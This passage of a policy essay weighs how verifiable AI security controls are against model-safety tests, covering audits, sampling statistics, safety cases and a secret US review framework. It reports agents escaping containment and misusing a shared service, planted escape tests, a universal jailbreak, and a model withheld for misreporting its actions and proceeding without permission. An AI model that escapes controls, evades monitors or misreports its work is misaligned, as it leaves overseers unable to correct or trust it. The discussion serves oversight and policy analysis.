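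Suppose the servers recorded 200 copies. The auditor picks 25 at random and checks that each has two approvals, dated before the copy, from people authorized to give them that day. If all 25 pass, the company mostly followed its rule. This is better evidence than a policy document or a screenshot of the settings, which shows only that the control existed on one day. Under a standard called SOC 2, accountants who audit technology companies issue Type I reports on the design of the controls on a given date and Type II reports on how the controls worked over several months.

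Random sampling is better at finding careless companies than at finding thieves. If one of the 200 copies was a theft, a sample of 25 would have a one in eight chance of including it. A computer could check all 200 in seconds, so auditors have little reason to sample for this control.

A control with a perfect record may still fail to stop someone who wants to get round it. To find out, testers have to try to get round it themselves, perhaps by requesting a copy with one approval or borrowing a colleague's login, and then see how staff respond. When OpenAI's agents misused a shared service in June, its monitoring tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff let the test continue. An auditor who checked only that alerts went off would have passed that control, while one who checked how staff had responded to a sample of past alerts might not have.

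*R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, suggests measuring a control by running the same tests with it switched off and on. Suppose testers plant 100 escape attempts each way, and 60 succeed without the control and none with it. Allowing for chance, the true success rate could be as low as about 51% without the control and as high as about 3% with it. The control therefore lets through at most about 6% of the escapes that would otherwise happen, at least for the kinds of attempt the testers thought of. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI now tests its own containment continuously by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet from inside its research systems.

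### What audits achieved in other industries

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares the American security rules for chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power, classified information, defence contractors, cloud services, health records and payment cards. It finds that the rules work less well if any of four elements is weak: an administrator with the authority, money and expertise to run the scheme; clear security requirements; verification of compliance; and consequences for companies that don't comply.

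Several of the schemes had trouble with at least one of these:

| Industry | How the overseer checks | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Health records | Random and targeted audits, breach reports, complaints | Early reliance on self-assessment hid widespread failures; the number of investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023 |
| Defence contractors | Contractors at first certified themselves | Audits in 2019 found some without multi-factor authentication or proper handling of software flaws |
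| Payment cards | Automated scans and outside assessors | Some scanners missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates |
| Cloud services for government | Outside assessors, then official authorisation | Delays led some agencies to use services that had no authorisation |
| Electricity | An industry body writes standards that the government approves and enforces | Some companies didn't fully follow the standards until a 2005 law allowed penalties |
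| Chemical plants | Officials review each plant's security plan | Officials left the cybersecurity guidance unchanged for more than ten years |

The health and defence cases are the best evidence for independent audits. In both, companies had vouched for their own security, and auditors then found that many lacked basic protections. Many defence contractors now need an outside assessment to win work. But the health regulator was at one point down to 60 investigators for more than a million organisations. A frontier AI regulator would be much easier to staff because it would have only a handful of companies to inspect.

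Mitch and colleagues had too little public data to say which schemes produce the best security. Their study is good evidence that audits get companies to follow rules, and weaker evidence that following the rules keeps attackers out.

Mitch and colleagues outline four options for AI. The strictest, which they call SAFE-AI, would need an act of Congress. A new institute in the Commerce Department would sort developers into tiers by the computing power used in training, with the top tier starting at 10^26 operations. Top-tier developers would write security plans, undergo regular audits and let government hackers try to break in. All covered developers would report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines would start at about $100,000 for gaps in paperwork and at $10 million for systemic failures, plus perhaps $5 million a day until the company fixed the problem. But Mitch and colleagues also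 suggest capping total fines at a share of revenue, such as 2%. For a company with revenue of $500 million, that cap would be $10 million, the same as the starting fine for a systemic failure, so the daily fines would add nothing.

Mitch and colleagues expect SAFE-AI to provide the most security and impose the heaviest burden on industry. The other three options are for the government to buy AI only from developers that pass a security assessment, for an industry consortium to certify its members, and for officials and companies to cooperate on standards and share intelligence. They present all four as illustrations and say the choice depends on how dangerous policymakers think the models are.

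For the security requirements themselves, they draw on an earlier RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, which sets out five levels:

| Security level | Attackers that it should probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who attack opportunistically and with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Organised criminals and company insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
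| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

SAFE-AI's basic controls would roughly match SL3, and its most demanding standards would aim for SL3 and SL4. So even the strictest of the four options would not try to stop a top-priority operation by the strongest states, arguably the kind of theft that worries Brundage most.

One of SAFE-AI's suggested standards would require developers to prevent sophisticated state attackers from reaching the weights. Auditors could not confirm this from records because, like a claim about a model, it covers far more cases than anyone can test. They can confirm that the individual controls are in place, but experts have to judge whether those controls together amount to SL4, based partly on how far the government's hackers got.

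### Do audits turn into checklists?

Many security professionals complain that audits reward paperwork. Jason Healey, a Columbia University scholar who has worked on cyber policy in the White House, argues against what he calls checklist compliance. In *New Innovations for Agility in Cyber Regulation and Compliance*, Healey (2026) points out that the blank template for a cloud company's security plan is more than 50 pages long. Finance industry representatives told the White House in 2023 that their senior security staff spent 30% to 50% or more of their time on compliance. That estimate may be high, because the industry wants the government to reduce the burden. The payment card certificates are stronger evidence, because some companies passed the check and were still easy to attack.

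The health and defence audits, however, found that many companies had neglected the basics where nobody checked, so a dull list of basics would have made them safer. Almost any checklist would have caught OpenAI's use of one login for many test workloads. Healey himself credits regulation in each industry with substantial improvements. His example of a pointless rule is that electricity companies must record everyone who enters a server room and keep the record for 90 days. The example is less persuasive for an AI laboratory, where investigators would want that record first if an employee walked out with the weights.

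Looser rules cause problems too. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university building that stores dangerous chemicals. Requiring a fence is easy to audit but makes little sense on an open campus, while requiring a secure site leaves the auditor to decide what is secure. The Pentagon once told contractors to correct flaws "in a timely manner". Healey says a company could fix a flaw within a month and later be punished because officials had expected a week.

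Healey would prefer companies to prove their security through constant testing. Netflix, for instance, randomly switches off parts of its systems to check that the service survives. Healey sits on the advisory board of a company that sells continuous security testing, but the idea suits frontier AI particularly well. Instead of relying on paperwork, a regulator could check OpenAI's 30-minute target for alerts by planting an agent that breaks out on purpose and timing the response, without warning the staff on duty.

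AI also has few good items for an audit checklist. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) noted that NIST's catalogue for ordinary cybersecurity has about 1,000 detailed controls and that AI had no equivalent. Two years later, Mitch and colleagues still described the standards for AI security as underdeveloped. Auditors can borrow most of what they need to check access to the weights from ordinary cybersecurity, but much less of what they need to check the containment of agents, the area that caused the trouble in 2026.

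### Testing what a model can do

A rule about the model might instead say that an ordinary user must not be able to carry out a serious cyber-attack with it. An assessor then has to find out what the model can do and whether its safeguards stop users from getting it to help with such an attack.

A capability test gives a model tools, time and practice tasks with known solutions, then counts how many tasks it solves. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A success like that shows that the model can do the task. A failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because better tools, more time or a cleverer prompt might have changed the result.

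Refusals make failures even harder to interpret, because a model that declines a task may still be able to do it. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, it counted refusals as successes, which could overstate what the model can do but avoids understating it. OpenAI disclosed this cautious choice, but a developer that counted refusals as failures could report a much less alarming score for the same model.

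Experts test the safeguards by trying to get past them. After six hours, the same institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, one that worked across many kinds of request. OpenAI then changed its safeguards and said its own tests confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak it had verified. But Transformer reported that the institute couldn't properly test that final version. Unlike an auditor checking last year's access logs, which can no longer change, the institute was examining a product that its developer was still repairing, and the public got a version that nobody outside the company had verified. A regulator could fix this fairly simply by requiring a last test of the exact version the company is about to release.

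How much a failed attack should raise confidence in a model depends on how often the same attackers break weak models compared with strong ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a way to calculate this. Suppose a team of experts can break 90% of weak models but only 10% of strong ones. If the team fails against a new model, the odds that the model is weak fall ninefold. If the team can instead break 85% of strong models, the same failure cuts the odds by only a third. A regulator therefore can't judge a developer's reported attack success rate without knowing how often the same attackers succeed against models known to be strong.

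According to Kumari in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic researchers argued in November that single prompts and refusal rates can mislead, because a model may refuse a dangerous question at the start of a conversation but answer it after a long exchange.

It is easier to show that a model is worse than its predecessor than to show that it is safe. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was less honest with users about what it had done than GPT-6 Astra, and more likely to continue tasks without asking permission. OpenAI could make that decision without defining an acceptable amount of deception. A rule that no model may do worse than the one it replaces would be fairly easy to write and check, but it would offer little protection if the first model was bad.

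### Safety cases

A safety case brings such results together in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers now write them for cars, health care and tall buildings, among other things (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

For the cyber-attack rule, a developer might claim that releasing the model won't help ordinary users break into networks. It could support this with three arguments, each backed by tests: the model refuses, a filter catches most of what the model doesn't refuse, and monitoring finds and bans the users who still get through. Suppose attackers get past the refusals 1% of the time, the filter 1% of the time and the monitoring 10% of the time. If these failures are independent, only one attempt in 100,000 succeeds.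 If the same wording gets past all three, the figure could be as high as one in 100. *R-BED* shows that, without evidence about how the failures are related, the developer can't claim a combined failure rate below the lowest individual one. Assuming independence can therefore change the estimate a thousandfold, so a good safety case states that assumption clearly enough for reviewers to challenge it.

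Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety-critical systems at the University of York, think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method. In other industries, engineers begin the safety case with the design and update it until the system retires. AI researchers have mostly written about arguments to justify releasing a model that already exists. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and test flights are only one step in showing that. Feakins and colleagues worry about "paper safety", in which a company writes the document to approve a decision it has already made. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, has gone further and argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead.

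These criticisms are fair, but they apply to how developers write safety cases. Regulators still need some explanation of why the test results show that a release is safe, and without one they have to work it out themselves.

In late 2026, safety cases for frontier models are more an ambition than a working method. In September OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines then covered only reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and left out internal use and release. By 18 November OpenAI's new processes included safety cases, and a model had to pass a safety review before internal use and again before public release. OpenAI staff and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversee those reviews. Mowshowitz, who is often critical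 of OpenAI, thought fully implementing the September plan would be far better than current practice but wasn't sure it would be enough.

### No specification to inspect

An auditor can check an access log against a rule, but can't check a model the same way because no document states what its training produced. The descriptions that some developers publish cover only how they want their models to behave. A legislature could forbid models with hidden aims, but an auditor couldn't find such aims by reading the weights.

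Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, may one day help auditors verify models. Researchers can sometimes find patterns in a model that correspond to particular concepts, and change its behaviour by adjusting them. They can't yet list everything that a model knows or is inclined to do, so finding nothing worrying is weak evidence that nothing worrying is there. In November OpenAI announced that Goodfire, an interpretability company, would analyse its models during training to help with debugging and alignment. Goodfire will publish what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is a sensible use of the technique at its current stage, but the technique is still far from giving regulators a test that a company could pass or fail.

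Developers also read the reasoning that a model writes down as it works, which is easier than reading its weights. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that on 30 November OpenAI proposed that the industry agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, with the first limit depending on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Monitoring is a promising subject for a rule because outsiders could test it by planting bad behaviour in a model's records and checking whether the monitor detects it.

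The yardstick that OpenAI suggests for the limits is less promising. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model gives the pieces that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that gives one piece of text a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options each time. Lower scores are better. OpenAI published its models' scores to help establish a common measure of progress, but they come from its internal code and outsiders can't verify them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. Thresholds based on the number of operations used in training, which Ball and Ramakrishnan criticised, miss much the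 same gains.

Without an agreed specification, the developer decides what "safe" means and when it has tested enough. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that such decisions often look technical. One example is how OpenAI counted Astra's refusals. Another is that OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor but released the model anyway, relying mainly on its alignment as the safeguard and saying it would accept no further loss of monitorability. Better science couldn't have settled whether that was acceptable, because it was a judgement about how much risk to run.

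Martino Lena complains that the European Commission, for all its new powers, still mostly enforces definitions that the companies wrote. She wants the Commission's AI Office to list the points in a model's life at which someone has to make this kind of judgement, and to make developers explain what they decided at each. The office could then compare companies and notice when one of them always makes the convenient choice. An auditor could check whether a company had explained each choice, but the proposal deliberately sets no standard for a good explanation, so a company that fully disclosed a reckless decision would still comply.

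No one can list in advance all the situations in which people will use a general-purpose model, and models may behave differently during testing.

### What a clean result leaves open

Auditors and model testers face the same statistical limit. Suppose that something fails with probability p each time, and that n independent trials, drawn at random from the cases that matter, all come out clean. The chance of that is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

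(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand described this rule for medical studies in 1983. The table uses the exact formula, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which matters only when n is small:

| Clean results | The failure rate could still be as high as | Failures at that rate in 10 million uses |
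|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11% | 1.1 million |
| 299 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

The top line shows the auditor with 25 clean approvals. With 200 copies in the year, the limit is slightly tighter because the auditor has seen an eighth of them. Even then, 21 could have skipped approval and the sample would still have come out clean about one time in twenty. These are upper limits, and the true rate may well be zero. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) likewise describes safety as "an upper bound, not a zero count".

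An auditor can escape the limit by having a computer check every copy a company made last year, but a model tester can't check every request that people will make next year. An auditor can also draw a random sample from a complete list, whereas testers write their own prompts and hope that these resemble real use. The bound holds only if failures happen by chance, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who goes looking for them.

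When a model test finds no failures, its runs are often less independent than they look. If a developer runs 30 tasks 100 times each, and a model that can do a task nearly always does it, the 3,000 results are closer to 30 trials as evidence, and the failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that, among results reported at or near zero, one from OpenAI came from repeated runs of a single task, Anthropic counted tasks on which the model had up to 30 attempts, and Google's number of attempts varied from 5 to 30. Some zeros were reported without the number of trials, so readers can't calculate an upper limit on the failure rate from them.

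Existing tests are useful for finding frequent problems, such as a chatbot that readily gives abusive replies, but nearly useless for showing that rare disasters won't happen. Kaur calculates that for harms that occur about once in 100 requests, 299 clean prompts are enough for a 95% limit. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, exceeds that. At that rate, 520 clean answers are stronger evidence than a single harmful one. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 requests, one harmful answer provides over 260 times as much evidence as 520 clean ones.

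More tests can't close that gap at a sensible price if an expert has to read the answers. At ten cents each, the 30 million tests on the bottom line would cost $3 million, which a frontier developer could afford. With expert review at $10 each, they would cost $300 million, and the model would probably be obsolete before the experts finished.

The 3/n rule also covers only the failures that testers know to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses failures they haven't seen. An old method, the Good–Turing estimate, illustrates the idea. If testers look at 3,000 sessions and find 12 types of failure that each occurred exactly once, the chance that the next session shows a new type is about 12/3,000, or 0.4%. The paper tested its own upper limit on this chance using 4,961 recorded sessions, where the right answer could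 be calculated exactly. That is a good check of the mathematics, but in a real release nobody has the full set of future sessions to compare with.

The checks on controls and on models compare as follows:

| Check | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of records | The company followed its rule in the cases checked | Whether the rule would stop a determined attacker |
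| Planted attack on a control | The control stopped these attackers | Better attackers and new methods |
| Capability test | If the model succeeds, it can do the task | If it fails, whether better prompts or tools would have helped |
| Attack on a model's safeguards | These attackers failed against this version in the time they had | Other attackers and later versions |
| Safety case | How the evidence supports the claim, and on which assumptions | Whether the assumptions are true |
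| Monitoring in use | How often known failures happen to real users | Failures that nobody recognises |

Testing a security control by attacking it has nearly the same limits as testing a model's safeguards that way. Security rules have the clearest advantage over safety rules when they require a company to keep records, because an auditor can finish checking a record of past events. They lose most of that advantage when they require the company to ensure that nobody ever gets in or out.

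### Who would do the checking

Security auditing is an established profession, but few people can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and many of them work for the developers. Kumari notes that companies still do much of the testing themselves.

Dean Ball, writing in a personal capacity, described the American government's position in June in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. Officials had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and OpenAI was apparently limiting GPT-5.6 to a few companies at the government's request. Ball wrote that nobody, including the officials, knew what a developer had to show to get approval. The government had hired someone who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic to run its testing centre and fired him within days, and the centre's staff had reportedly spent much of the crisis under an order to stop work. Ball's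 employer, OpenAI, has an interest in faster approvals, but an official with no standard and no testers can only approve everything or refuse everything, and on his account would always refuse.

Britain has more capable testers but can't require companies to give them access. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic didn't give the AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, and a few days later committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

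Outside evaluators have lately gained much better access at OpenAI. Its agreements with Goodfire, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce let them see material such as unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation. Apollo will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers, and test whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect them. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Such access lets an evaluator see how a model came to behave as it does, which is close to the evidence from throughout development that Feakins and colleagues want in a safety case. However, OpenAI chose the evaluators, and they can advise it but can't stop a release.

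A regulator with few people who understand models should probably assign them to work that ordinary auditors can't do. Accounting firms can check access logs and staff responses to alerts, so the model experts could run capability tests and examine the weakest steps of a company's safety case.

### Continuous safety management

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wants regulators to rely less on testing AI systems before release. His Fortune article, *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026), proposes an AI Safety Management System in which independent assessors would continuously evaluate systems, with certification only as a minimum. Duties would grow with a system's impact, its autonomy and the number of people exposed to it. Companies that monitored in good faith, disclosed incidents and fixed problems quickly would have some legal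 protection. Stoica compares this with driving and medicine, where people have to qualify before they start and then answer for what they do.

Stoica co-founded Arena, a company that ranks AI models by how users judge them, so he could gain from a market in continuous evaluation. His argument still follows from the scale of use. A popular model may handle 10 million requests from real users in a day, which is far more evidence than any test before release could provide.

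A regulator could use the 3/n rule to decide how fast to widen access. If a model has had n clean uses, then over the next N uses the expected number of failures is at most about 3N/n, provided the new users resemble the old ones:

| Clean uses so far | Next stage of release | Expected failures in that stage, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 30,000 uses | 30 |
| 30,000 | 300,000 uses | 30 |
| 300,000 | 3 million uses | 30 |
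| 3,000 | 10 million uses at once | 10,000 |

Releasing the model in stages, each ten times as large as the last, limits the likely damage to about 30 failures before the developer can stop and fix the problem. Going straight from 3,000 tests to 10 million uses could allow 10,000 failures. The method works only if the developer notices each failure, which is realistic when an agent deletes files but much less so when a patient follows wrong medical advice at home.

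Continuous management would also reward good logs, alerts and practised incident response, so a regulator who cares about model safety would end up auditing security controls. The logs would also provide evidence about the model that pre-release tests could not.

Stoica's comparison with people doesn't hold where a single failure would be intolerable. The law can punish most crimes after they happen because one criminal can usually do only limited damage, but governments ban private citizens from keeping nerve agents instead of waiting to punish those who use them. For the few abilities that could kill thousands of people, even one failure is too many, let alone 30 at each stage, so regulators have to rely on capability tests and strict limits on access before release. A developer that publishes its weights can't use the staged method either.

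## Whether security rules earn public trust

Critics of a security-only priority point out that an audit of a company's access logs can show how well the company guards its AI system, but not whether the system gives patients good advice or treats benefit claimants fairly. Most people will never have a reason to think about model weights, but many will have a chatbot handle their complaint or an algorithm sort their job application.

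The Commons business committee, which listed the ten gaps in British law, also claimed that AI won't spread through the economy unless people trust it. If so, even a minister who cares only about growth should want more than secure laboratories. The claim seems about half right. Distrust may well slow AI in medicine and education, because a patient can refuse an AI diagnosis and a school can decline to buy a tutoring system. But a loan applicant can't refuse the bank's scoring system, and the bank will probably keep using it as long as it makes money. Even if her distrust doesn't slow adoption, she needs someone to check the system because it may treat her badly.

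### What the surveys show

In September 2026, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that nearly two-thirds of Americans in its recent polling thought government policy would probably not make sure AI is used appropriately. A majority expected AI to take away jobs. Both worries concern how people use AI, and a company could guard its weights perfectly and still use its models inappropriately. But the first finding is about confidence in the government, so a strict model-safety law from the same government might not raise that confidence much.

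*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which about 48% described themselves as worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% as optimistic or excited. Many were enthusiastic about its use in science and health care. Their concerns included jobs, social stability and national security, so people who put security first can claim some support from the survey too.

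Neither survey shows what kind of assurance would change people's minds. To find out, a pollster would have to ask people to choose between options such as an outside audit of a company's security, a government test of its model, and a right to appeal an AI system's decision. The two surveys' results are consistent with the public wanting more than security, but they don't establish it.

### A review with unpublished rules

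Secrecy is a separate reason to doubt that security rules will earn trust, and the main American example is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives the text, which sets up a voluntary review:

1. The NSA runs a classified test of models' abilities in cyber-attack and defence. Its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
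2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the officials choose those partners together.

An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. CBS News reported that Trump called off an earlier signing because he didn't want to slow innovation. The test covers only cyber abilities, so a model that is highly capable in biology but poor at hacking could fall outside the review.

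The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a shift in federal policy from AI safety to AI security. It warns that the review will have gaps if large developers stay away, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also notes that collecting sensitive details of many models in government systems would create a target for hackers.

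Lawyers quickly noticed the review's secrecy. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that developers may not know in advance whether the review covers their models, and that the public won't get the usual chance to comment on the criteria. Foreign developers would also have to give their models to an American intelligence agency. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified test with the EU's AI Act, whose criteria are public.

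De Mooy (2026) makes the fullest criticism in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. She accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, but objects that a developer, a customer or a member of Congress can't find out what makes a model covered, what happens when the 30 days run out, who gets early access, how to appeal, or what officials will tell the public. About 100 organisations had early access by August, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. The government had also used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, without warning the businesses that relied on them.

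Neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results, or even say that it took place. CBS News reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive". The public knows about that review because Altman chose to mention it, but doesn't know what the reviewers found.

### How much has to stay secret

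The White House argues that parts of the process must stay secret because the tests may contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. This is a good argument for keeping the tests themselves secret. If a task asks a model to break into a particular kind of system, other countries can learn from it which break-ins the NSA thinks possible, and a developer who has seen the tasks can train a model to pass or fail them.

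De Mooy agrees that some technical detail should stay classified, but notes that the American government published the key lengths that triggered export controls on encryption while keeping its assessment methods secret. She proposes that officials publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, and report each year how many models they reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. This information seems unlikely to help a hostile state.

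Developers could build models that stay just below a public threshold, as Ball and Ramakrishnan expect them to do with computing limits. De Mooy would therefore use a threshold only to decide which models need a closer look.

The White House has been more secretive than the classified tests require. Speaking of unclassified materials, a spokesperson told reporters "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The national security argument doesn't apply to those materials, and the spokesperson gave no other reason.

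Very little about the White House's AI framework has come out since August. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September over what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (Berg, 2026, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). A week later, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Democrats in Washington were still pressing for answers in October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

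On 30 October the government told Protect Democracy that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. The official index, described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), includes a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld it under exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and privileged internal documents, and said it couldn't separate out any part for release. The refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

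Some of the seven pages may well be sensitive, but companies can't sensibly volunteer for a scheme without knowing its terms, so at least some of them must have learned things the public isn't allowed to know. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the companies that had read the rules were the big ones, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Secrecy therefore adds to the advantage that large developers already have under security rules.

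Secrecy in Washington also weakens checks elsewhere. According to Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of a Politico report, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. A senior American official said the aim was to secure American systems first. That is reasonable for an American official, but the request could leave the British public relying on a test whose criteria and results their own government can't see.

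The government also has its own interest in the models it reviews, because it is a customer for them. Three days after the June order, Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. Guariglia told Congress in June that the NSA had kept a software flaw called EternalBlue open for surveillance, and that criminals and hostile states later found and used it. A model under review might find many such flaws. The June order rightly sets up a clearinghouse to find and patch them, but Protect Democracy asked for the terms on which companies join it and received nothing.

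Guariglia argues that excessive classification and overly broad protection of companies' commercial information block oversight by Congress. He wants a law on classified information that would restore checks on the executive. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, adds that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view as well as public releases.

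### Trust but verify

California has tried to earn trust by making companies disclose more. After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Newsom asked three academics to lead a study of how the state should govern AI. In the resulting report, published in June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues called their approach "trust but verify". They argued that companies know most about their own models, so the state should let them design their own safety practices but make them publish enough for others to check.

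The report drew on the history of consumer products and energy and found that industry expertise works best alongside independent checks. It recommended whistleblower protection, a system for reporting harmful incidents, and legal protection for outside researchers who test models. It covered both sides of the dispute over priorities. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) lists cybersecurity practices and pre-release risk assessments among the topics developers should be open about.

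SB 53 turned much of this into law. In the Carnegie report of November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and others defend the approach. They argue that a state that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. A disclosure law produces evidence while the state decides what else to do. They also concede that California has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Both changes concern the "verify" half of the approach, which is still much weaker than the "trust" half.

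Better checking would still leave a good deal unverified. SB 53 sets no minimum standard that would let officials fail a weak plan, and they can't check a claim that nobody has made. Bommasani and colleagues left jobs and the future of work out of the report on frontier models that they wrote at the governor's request. Perfect verification therefore wouldn't address the fear of losing work, which most Americans in the CBS poll shared.

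Outsiders cannot currently check some of the claims AI developers make. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that even the best outside assessments of AI companies lack features that are standard in older industries, such as auditors who draw extensively on confidential information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a short audit of one system to continuous checking designed to work even if someone tries to deceive the auditor. According to Altiorem's summary of the paper, there is not yet a reliable way to confirm developers' claims about either safety or security, so giving priority to security does not avoid the problem.

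### Who pays the auditor

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long, and Trump called it "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of its board. The aim is to give companies, customers and the public more confidence in advanced AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

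According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't create a common auditor appointed by the government or prescribe a testing method, so each company can choose and pay its own auditor. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies would hire their auditors by 31 December and have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before settling the standards that the auditor will check it against.

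When a developer pays its auditor, the auditor can have a financial reason to write a lenient report. In a hypothetical case, an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. A critical report would have a 50% chance of losing her the contract, for an expected loss of $5 million. A lenient report would have a 10% chance of being exposed, which would lose her $20 million in other business, for an expected loss of $2 million. If she cares only about money, she writes the lenient report.

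A regulator can change this in two ways. If it assigns auditors for fixed terms, an auditor can write a critical report without losing her contract. If it re-examines audits often enough to raise the chance of exposure to one in three, leniency costs her about $6.7 million on average, and honesty becomes more profitable. The second remedy is the idea behind the "auditor of auditors" that Altiorem lists among the paper's recommendations. The proposal is modeled on the board that Congress created in 2002, after scandals such as Enron, to inspect the accountants of public companies. Legal protection for good-faith safety research would also help, because researchers the developer hasn't hired have no contract to lose.

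Few people understand frontier models, so some conflicts of interest will remain whoever pays. The Carnegie report discloses its contributors' later job moves. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the 2025 study, has gone to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, has gone to OpenAI. Another contributor now works at the California office that receives companies' incident reports. They all moved after finishing their work, and this doesn't make the report wrong. But that may not reassure a public that already doubts the government.

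### Why controls might earn more trust

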